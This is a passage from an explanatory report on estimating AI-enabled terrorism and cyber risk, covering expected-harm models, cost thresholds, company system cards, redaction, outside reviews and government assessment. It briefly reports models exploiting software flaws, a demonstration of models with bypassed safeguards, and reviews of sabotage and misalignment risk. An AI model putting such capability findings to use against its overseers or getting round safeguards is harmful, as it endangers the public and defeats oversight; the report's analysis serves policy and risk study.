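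Now suppose the groups get AI. Two more groups decide the attack is within their reach, every group tries slightly more often, and the chance of success rises to 3 percent. The expected harm becomes 12 × 0.6 × 0.03 × 50, or 10.8 deaths a year. Two factors grew by a fifth and one by half, which together make the risk 2.16 times as high.

The chance of success is often the least certain factor. The table holds the 12 groups and the 0.6 attempts constant and varies only how much AI improves that chance.

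| AI multiplies the chance of success by | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 10.8 |
| 2 | 4% | 14.4 |
| 4 | 8% | 28.8 |

Two analysts who agree about everything else could therefore report 7.2 and 28.8 deaths a year. A trial can narrow the gap, but perhaps not by much. Active Site's combined estimate for a typical laboratory task ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI, which would put the result here between 5.3 and 18.9 deaths a year. This range treats one laboratory task as if it were the whole attack. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

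Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the factors are linked. Suppose half of the five yearly attempts in the original example come from competent groups, which have a 3 percent chance of success and kill 80 people per success. The other half come from less competent groups, which have a 1 percent chance of success and kill 20. The averages are still 2 percent and 50 deaths, but the expected harm is 6.5 deaths a year instead of 5, because the groups most likely to succeed also kill the most people when they do.

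### Where the numbers come from

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure that borrows from nuclear safety and finance.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a kind of attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so the team keeps those that are common or plausible and that AI might affect.
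2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and split the chance of success into the steps an attacker has to complete.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose measurements that indicate what an AI model can do, such as its scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the experts' estimates into a range for the total harm.

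The baseline comes from records of past attacks, case studies and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with plenty of data. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that credible baselines are hard to set in biology, where the data are uncertain and much of the skill is tacit.

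In the fourth step, the team compromises by using benchmarks, which, unlike uplift trials, are cheap to repeat on each new model. The experts then have to judge how much a model with a given score would help an attacker, so the risk estimate depends mostly on the fifth step.

In expert elicitation, each expert first makes estimates alone, so that a confident colleague can't sway the rest. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates privately, and the organisers combine the results. For every factor, each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a figure for how sure they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. People asked for all four tend to be less overconfident than people asked only for a best guess and a range.

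The team doesn't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85 percent of the time. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so AI could multiply the rate for such a step by 1.18 at most. For the same reason, a very capable chatbot may barely raise the risk if it only helps with steps that were already easy.

The team uses Monte Carlo simulation for the last step. A computer picks a value for each factor at random from an expert's range, multiplies the values, records the answer, and repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose experts are 90 percent sure that each factor in the worked example lies between half and twice its stated value. Multiplying all the lowest values gives 0.7 deaths a year and multiplying all the highest gives 173, but four independent guesses are unlikely to all be that wrong in the same direction. Random draws would put about 90 percent of the answers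 between 2.7 and 43. The wider range is more realistic if a single mistaken belief, such as too much faith in chatbots, influenced all four guesses.

An analyst can also get the structure of an attack wrong. Multiplying the chances of success at each step is correct when the attacker has to complete every step, but sometimes there are several ways past the same obstacle and only one has to work. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that a model with only one route understates the risk. For example, two independent routes that each have a 10 percent chance of working give the attacker a 19 percent chance of getting past the obstacle.

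### Nine kinds of cyberattack

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine cyber scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

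Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team invited 43 specialists and nine accepted. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, so that expert seems to have overlooked the baseline. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

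For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times that of the simulated experts. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, so the results for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

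The two scenarios in which the estimated risk fell are a reason for caution about the method. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, without its few very high values, and this alone lowers the average. Part of the apparent fall may therefore reflect how the computer filled in the ranges.

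Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can say which factor they dispute, and because evidence can show a number to be wrong. For example, a prediction of ten times the damage from cyberattacks becomes doubtful if the yearly damage hardly changes, while a claim that AI makes attacks "significantly" easier is hard to test.

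This works for common crimes but not for rare attacks. In the worked example, the groups would average one successful attack per decade without AI and about two with it. Even without AI, about a quarter of decades would have two or more successful attacks by chance, so ten years of records would not be enough to tell whether AI had made a difference.

### When the baseline is zero

The method works worst for the attacks that worry people most. If no amateur has attempted a kind of attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero. Multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero, which would mean that AI could never create a new danger. Dividing the risk with AI by a baseline of zero is undefined. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that choosing realistic absolute numbers for such an attack is a different task from estimating how much an existing risk has grown.

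Suppose an analyst knows that AI would lead to one attempt a year at an attack nobody has tried before, and that a success would kill 5,000 people. If the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.5 deaths a year, and if it is 1 in 100, the expected harm is 50. With no past attempts to study, the analyst could defend either probability, so the estimate could vary a hundredfold even though the other inputs are known exactly.

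How serious this is depends on how the attack is new. If it is new only in speed or cost, there is a baseline and the method works as intended. If it is new to the actor, analysts can at least study how states or specialists fared. If it is new to the world, analysts have neither a baseline nor earlier attempts to study, and Murray and colleagues say that threats nobody has foreseen need a different method. They also admit that their way of choosing scenarios favours familiar attacks, which they think is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

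An attack that has never happened can still have a real chance of happening. If the chance were 6 percent every year, there would be about a 5 percent probability of seeing no attack in 50 years. Fifty years without an attack is therefore evidence against a yearly chance much above 6 percent, but it can't show whether the true figure is 1 percent or one in a million, and it covers the years before attackers had AI.

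*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes writing detailed scenarios of unprecedented events, then using insurers' models to estimate how often such losses would occur and how large they would be. Insurers price some rare disasters, and a good scenario may reveal a step that everyone had overlooked. But the scenario's writer still has to guess how often it would happen.

### Two estimates for terrorism

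Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that, without AI help, the chance of an individual or a very small group deliberately starting an epidemic is 0.15 percent a year. He then assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to produce a virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points, and also helped them write workable plans. Without new safeguards, this would raise the chance to 1.0 percent a year and the expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The assumption is strong, since Active Site's trial found no increase on its main measure.

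Righetti's ranges are very wide. The chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, and the top of the range without AI, 1.4 percent, is higher than his central estimate with AI. The 14,000 deaths also appear to be the median result of his simulation, whereas expected harm is by definition an average. The average is higher than the median because a small number of very deadly epidemics pull it up. Multiplying his central estimates, a 1.0 percent chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if one occurs, gives 25,000 deaths.

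His model is more useful for showing how the factors interact. When he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 percent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness to try, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000. An uplift trial measures skill, not willingness, so it could miss most of the increase in expected deaths if people become more willing to try something once it looks achievable.

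Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records, made their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1 percent a year without AI and 0.6 percent with it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed a larger group of 46 experts and 22 forecasters. The experts' median estimate for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain levels of ability. All three estimates imply that the risk would grow to between five and seven times its level without these AI abilities.

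The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Righetti's reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning, and he found his forecasters through the larger survey. Some reviewers also gave ranges for the same factor that did not overlap. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, reached very different conclusions using similar models. A year later, Anterola and colleagues looked at biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence to support any numerical estimate. Righetti's estimate is useful for identifying which assumptions matter, but it is not reliable enough to quote as a forecast.

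In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) asked whether smaller wars, such as civil wars and proxy wars, increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI advances. Their model has three factors: how often attacks are attempted, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. They judged how likely each factor is to rise, using phrases from the British government's scale for intelligence assessments rather than numbers. The table shows these judgements, and its last column separately rates how good the evidence is.

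| Pathway | More attempts | More successes | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

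Confidence in the first pathway is moderate because fighters are known to carry skills out of wars, but nobody has yet seen them carry AI capabilities the same way. Documented plots support the second, though the judgement about future AI agents goes beyond that evidence. Confidence in the third is low because there is no known case of AI enabling cooperation between groups that could not otherwise have worked together. Most of the near-term ratings are lower. For example, there is only a realistic possibility that AI help with planning will increase attempts or successes, and it is unlikely to increase severity.

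Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more of these wars would probably increase the expected harm. They stress that their ratings describe the direction of a change and not its size. A "highly likely" increase in the success rate could be from 2 percent to 2.1 percent, so a reader can't multiply the ratings together or use them to set a budget. The ratings also assume that armed groups will get sufficiently capable AI. Because the spread of AI contributes to more than one pathway, the analysis may count it twice. The argument that the risk is growing is reasonable, but the growth could be tiny.

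### What would justify acting

Governments and companies have to make decisions before the estimates are good. A simple rule is to act when the benefit is greater than the cost:

*probability × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would cause a loss of $5 billion, including a value for lives lost, and that a $10 million safeguard would prevent a fifth of that loss. If the attack were certain, the safeguard would save $1 billion. It is therefore worth buying if the probability of the attack is above 1 percent ($10 million divided by $1 billion). The probability and the cost have to cover the same period.

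The analyst can use the threshold to judge how good the estimate needs to be. If experts put the probability somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because every figure in the range justifies the safeguard. If their range is 0.2 to 5 percent, the decision depends on who is right, and better evidence may be worth paying for. The threshold also depends on the other terms. If the safeguard would prevent only a fiftieth of the loss, the probability has to exceed 10 percent to justify it.

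Anterola and colleagues provide an example from cybersecurity. Laws in California and New York require AI companies to address the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The team used the $1 billion figure as a benchmark. Relying mostly on their own guesses, they estimated that public access to the most advanced models would add $67.9 billion a year to the world's losses from cyberattacks. When they assumed that defenders' use of AI cancelled three quarters of the harm from the most common crimes, the estimate fell to $30.7 billion, still far above the benchmark.

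A very uncertain estimate can therefore still support a decision. In this case, though, the comparison overstates the case for alarm. The laws refer to a single incident, as the team acknowledges, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from small frauds and common malware over a year, so the figure is weak evidence about terrorism.

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can enforce this limit because engineers can test parts and airlines fly millions of hours. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do, without accounting for how many people would misuse it or how much harm they would cause.

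Limits on capability are easier to check, but they can lead to odd results. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "High" under its own policy, which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

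### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

Critics of the rule point out that anyone can get the answer they want by imagining a bigger disaster. For the same safeguard at the same cost, a loss of $500 billion lowers the threshold from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and a loss of $50 trillion lowers it to one in a million. Nobody can prove that the chance of an imagined attack is below one in a million, so nobody can show that the safeguard isn't worth its cost. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. The same arithmetic favors handing it over, because you can't be completely certain that the promise is false.

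The objection is particularly serious when the evidence is secret, because the same agency may estimate both the probability and the size of the loss and then request the funding.

One reply is that probability should fall as the imagined loss grows, because a bigger attack usually needs more things to go right. If an attack is ten times as deadly but a hundred times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected harm. Probability often falls this fast, but not always. Most of the estimates that Righetti compared put the average death toll of an epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced those averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so more than half of the expected harm may come from the rarest events, about which the least is known.

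A better reply is that the rule also counts how much of the loss the safeguard would prevent and what the safeguard would cost, and advocates of drastic action tend to neglect both. If a warning is so vague that nobody can explain how the safeguard would stop the attack, there is no reason to think it would prevent a fifth of the loss, or any of it. The cost includes the price of the safeguard, useful research that people can't do, protection against likelier attacks that the money could have bought, and the damage from a false alarm, which in the case of Iraq included a war. Once both terms are counted, a large imagined loss is not enough by itself to justify drastic action.

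Some people would ignore any probability below a fixed level, such as one in a million. That stops the mugger, but the level is arbitrary, and a company could easily abuse the rule by dividing one serious risk into a thousand scenarios, each improbable enough to ignore.

A more practical approach is to require that a claim be at least plausible, with a clear actor and clear steps, before anyone multiplies its probability by a loss. Officials would then sometimes dismiss a warning that was vague but correct. They can reduce that risk by responding to weak claims with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, or by paying for a test. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so a trial of that size could be worth running before spending $10 million on a safeguard, if at least one possible result would change the decision.

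## How companies and scientists report dangers they do not describe

To judge whether a warning about AI is plausible, readers often have to start with a document that an AI company wrote about its own model. The most important of these documents is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to explain how it tested the model and what it found. System cards can be more than 200 pages long, but they seldom include the questions testers asked about weapons or the model's answers.

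### From a test to an announcement

The process starts with a threshold, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so this threshold concerns attacks that would be new to the attacker. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons, which would mostly lead to attacks that are new to the world.

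Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It runs most of the tests itself, but outside evaluators also contribute to its decisions. It then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, chooses the safeguards, decides who may use the model and publishes a system card. An outsider could find a mistake at any of these stages, but usually sees only the card.

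Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes some judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the biology results from Anthropic's November card. Participants used Mythos 5.2 to work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders scored their reports. No report got more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the equivalent estimate for another recent Claude model was 8.4 days. Most participants also said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

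The feasibility scores are reassuring, but the time saved is not. However, nobody measured the 15 days, and people often misjudge how much AI has helped them, as Active Site's laboratory trial suggested. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many of these cards, agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. Unless Anthropic publishes such a number, readers can see the results rise from one card to the next but can't tell how close a model is to the threshold. Mowshowitz describes the procedure as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", though he thinks it usually leads to good decisions.

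### Showing a danger and failing to rule it out

Many tests of AI models are fairly cheap to run, and a model that fails them is probably not dangerous. When a model passes, the company can no longer rule out the danger, but it hasn't shown that the danger is real. The written part of a driving test works in a similar way. A learner who fails it isn't ready to drive alone, but the examiner needs a road test to find out whether a learner who passes is ready.

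In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also called this a precaution, and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for CBRN, which is set below the level Google considers dangerous.

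None of the three companies had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model. They still had good reason to act, because a filter, unlike an attack, can be undone later. Their decisions were precautions and don't prove that AI can give terrorists biological weapons.

Such a finding can also remain unsettled for years. A company that has already turned on its safeguards may have little reason to pay for a thorough trial if it would keep them on regardless of the result.

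Anthropic's language about CB-1 has since become firmer. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it used the same phrase for Claude Opus 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. By September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". The later wording describes what the model can do, while the earlier wording describes a policy. The change may be deliberate, or the summary of the September card may be loosely worded.

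Anthropic has been less sure about CB-2. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The older threshold was whether AI could "significantly help" threat actors, so the same opinion might have counted as crossing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the threshold for novel weapons among the parts of its policy that had changed. The new wording may be justified, since almost any useful tool "helps". But someone who reads only that the model "does not cross CB-2" would miss a serious warning about states and rich organisations. The warning is much less informative about most terrorist groups, which are not well resourced.

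### The model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's 244-page system card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not offering commercially. The case concerns cyberattacks by anyone, including criminals and states, rather than terrorism specifically, but it is an example of a company withholding a product over a danger that it described only in part.

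Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* claimed that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the makers of the software, across critical infrastructure. Publishing a full list would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead gave early access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

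Anthropic also published its test results and a long technical account of what the model could do. Specialists could check the examples in the account, but a total of "thousands" of flaws is hard to interpret until software makers fix them and announce the fixes. Some of the flaws might be of little use to an attacker.

Some officials heard more in classified briefings. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. OpenAI, which had restricted access to a hacking model of its own, said it had also briefed other congressional committees and the White House. Both companies were arranging for federal agencies to use the models.

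The best outside confirmation came from AISI, which found that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually dangerous, but not its count of flaws. The partners could confirm flaws in their own software, but they were not neutral, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also selling access to the model. Another Axios article, headlined "New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics", attributed this view to early testers. If they were right, the attacks would differ from earlier ones mainly in speed. Faster attacks can still be serious, because once a flaw becomes public, attackers try to exploit it before it is repaired. Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write code exploiting a Windows flaw that was already public.

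Anthropic ended the hold-back quickly, going from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes, the public got Fable 5, which passes questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. A small group of defenders got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. By November, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version.

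These events could mean that Anthropic needed about two months to build good filters, that it overstated the danger in April, or that it was impatient to sell the model in June. Anthropic tested the safeguards itself and had outsiders attack them before the release, but the public still depends mostly on the company's account of how well they worked.

### When an outsider sees the evidence

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their assessment did not concern terrorism, but a company could let outsiders examine its evidence about weapons in the same way. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it is giving evaluators deep access and letting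 them publish their conclusions. The evaluators include SecureBio, whose researchers worked on one of the biology trials.

METR interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

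The public can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other evaluators might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

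Readers can still learn a good deal about the reviewer, METR. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it was not allowed to discuss. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It added that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

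The outsiders' access also let them compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the private version, where the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions don't contradict each other, because the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the public one sounds more certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

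A committee of the British parliament then asked for the unredacted assessment. On December 4, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. Byrne argued that a good reason for not publishing something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for the report by December 11. The argument is strong because the harm Anthropic described would come from competitors learning its methods, and members of parliament are not competitors. But Anthropic may doubt that the committee can keep the document secret.

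The terms of such reviews differ a lot. For another part of the August report, Anthropic could veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only the company's internal report, not the evidence behind it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on the redactions in the public version. A reviewer's agreement is more believable if it has also publicly disagreed with the company, as METR has. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

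### Bird flu, toxic molecules and information hazards

Biologists had to decide what to withhold long before AI companies did. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

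The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers while governments and scientists argued. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments in January 2012, and the pause lasted about a year. The plan was to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do it. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the board read revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

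While the papers were secret, the public heard about a deadly virus that spread through the air. Fouchier later clarified that the ferrets infected that way had not died. Other scientists couldn't read the paper and correct this misunderstanding, though secrecy alone did not cause it.

In the other case, scientists decided for themselves what to withhold, without needing approval from an official board. Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory for protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to a conference to discuss how its technology could be misused. To prepare, they had their software look for toxic molecules, and in less than six hours it proposed about 40,000. With two co-authors, they described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*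 in March 2022 but withheld the molecules.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so 40,000 is only a count of predictions. The list included some known chemical weapons, which suggests that the software's scores had some predictive value, but readers cannot tell how many of the unfamiliar molecules would be toxic or could be made. An expert body could have checked a sample confidentially and published only the percentage that looked realistic.

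The two cases involve different kinds of information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2011, distinguished the hazard of specific data from that of a general idea. The bird flu papers contained data that a reader would need to repeat the work. The drug researchers kept their data secret but published the idea, which might be enough for someone with similar software and training to do the same work. They judged that warning other chemists was worth that risk.

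Bostrom also described attention hazards, where the harm comes from pointing out something that is already known. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to produce. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fell. There is therefore as much reason to avoid dramatic public warnings as detailed ones, because even a vague warning that contains no method can do harm, especially if terrorists learn from it that a weapon has become easy to make.

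### What each kind of disclosure lets a reader check

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, companies and scientists have several options, which leave readers with different things to check.

| Form | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted document | Whether the remaining argument makes sense, and where the gaps are | That the missing parts support the conclusion |
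| Outside reviewer's summary | Who the reviewer is, what access and conflicts of interest they had, and who could edit the summary | The reviewer's judgement of the evidence |
| Confidential briefing | That it took place, and what those present did afterwards | Everything that was said |
| Delayed release | Everything, once the details are out | The whole claim until then |

Redaction only helps if readers can see where something has been removed. The February report that METR criticised had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. It would have looked complete to a reader. A company can avoid this problem by listing what it left out and giving a reason for each omission, such as danger, privacy or competition.

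GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* page uses a mild form of redaction, listing the results of the chatbot test under "Platform A" to "Platform D" so readers can't match a plan to a product. All four products produced plans, so leaving out their names does not weaken the main finding. GAO also completed the report on October 16, about a month before releasing it to the public. Such a delay can give companies time to fix problems.

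Briefings are risky as evidence partly because they can be very persuasive. In the spring of 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of AI models whose safeguards had been bypassed. One member, August Pfluger, told reporters that what he saw was "very scary". The audience at such a demonstration can see that a model answers, but not how often it fails or what a search engine would have provided. Briefings are more useful if someone in the audience can ask to see the failed attempts and run their own test.

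Delayed release suits software flaws, which lose most of their danger once people install the repairs. It works less well for biology, where a dangerous method may stay dangerous. A company that plans to release a document later can first publish its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. When the document comes out, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has changed the text. This proves that the company had the document when it published the fingerprint, but not that the contents are true.

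Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, and much of the evidence about that risk would be of little use to a terrorist. Her argument is weaker for the details of weapons tests, which could serve as instructions. But the danger of the subject is a poor reason for a company not to say how many experts it used, how they scored the answers, what the comparison group achieved or what result would have changed its decision. Publishing this information would not teach anyone to make a weapon.

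### Whether alarm is a form of marketing

Critics say AI companies exaggerate danger to make their products seem powerful or to encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals. The suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator much less capable than 2026 models, because of possible misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

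The Mythos case gives critics some support. Anthropic announced that a model was too dangerous to release, which drew a great deal of attention, and two months later sold a model of the same class to the public at twice the price of its Opus models. Customers who have heard that a model can break into almost any computer system may well expect it to be good at ordinary programming.

The companies' defenders reply that holding back a finished product costs money and lets competitors catch up, and that filters which block harmless questions annoy paying customers. After Sacks's accusation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that a California law the company had supported applied only to the largest developers. The best reply in the Mythos case is that AISI tested the model and found it very good at hacking, which supports the company's claim even if the claim was also good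 for business.

The public statement about research speed in Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the private one, which also counts against the charge, since the charge implies that companies make their findings sound worse than they are. A company whose model is near a threshold has a reason to play down the danger, because crossing the threshold can bring extra work, delays and awkward questions from regulators. A sceptical reader should therefore worry more about understatement when a system card places a new model just below a threshold. Exaggeration is a bigger worry in an announcement about a model that customers can't yet buy, because the company faces no such penalty there.

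## How governments check capabilities that are not public

Governments can check an AI company's warning in two ways that journalists and most researchers cannot. Their staff can test a model before its public release, and their security agencies know something about the people who might misuse it. Britain and the United States both have official testers, and in October 2026 Britain announced a centre where testers and intelligence officers would work together. Both governments keep most of what they learn about terrorism secret, so outsiders largely have to judge whether the arrangements are likely to produce honest answers.

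### MI5's new centre

Ken McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) in his annual speech on October 13. AITAC is part of MI5 and, Constantin reports, draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Khanna (2026) writes in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* that it will produce "all-source assessments". These combine all available evidence, which here could include an informant's report, a seized phone and a laboratory test of a model.

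Combining the expertise of investigators and scientists could fill a gap in police files. If officers find a suspect's conversation with a chatbot, investigators can establish what the suspect asked and did next. AISI's scientists can judge whether the chatbot's answer was correct and whether an hour with a search engine would have produced the same thing. Neither group could easily work out alone whether AI had made the suspect more dangerous.

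McCallum said the centre would "separate the bluster from the realities". Asked how, he said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments would not offer competing views. Ministers have good reason to want this, because otherwise a department that promotes the AI industry and one that fears attacks could each bring its own expert to a meeting, and the minister would have no way to choose between them.

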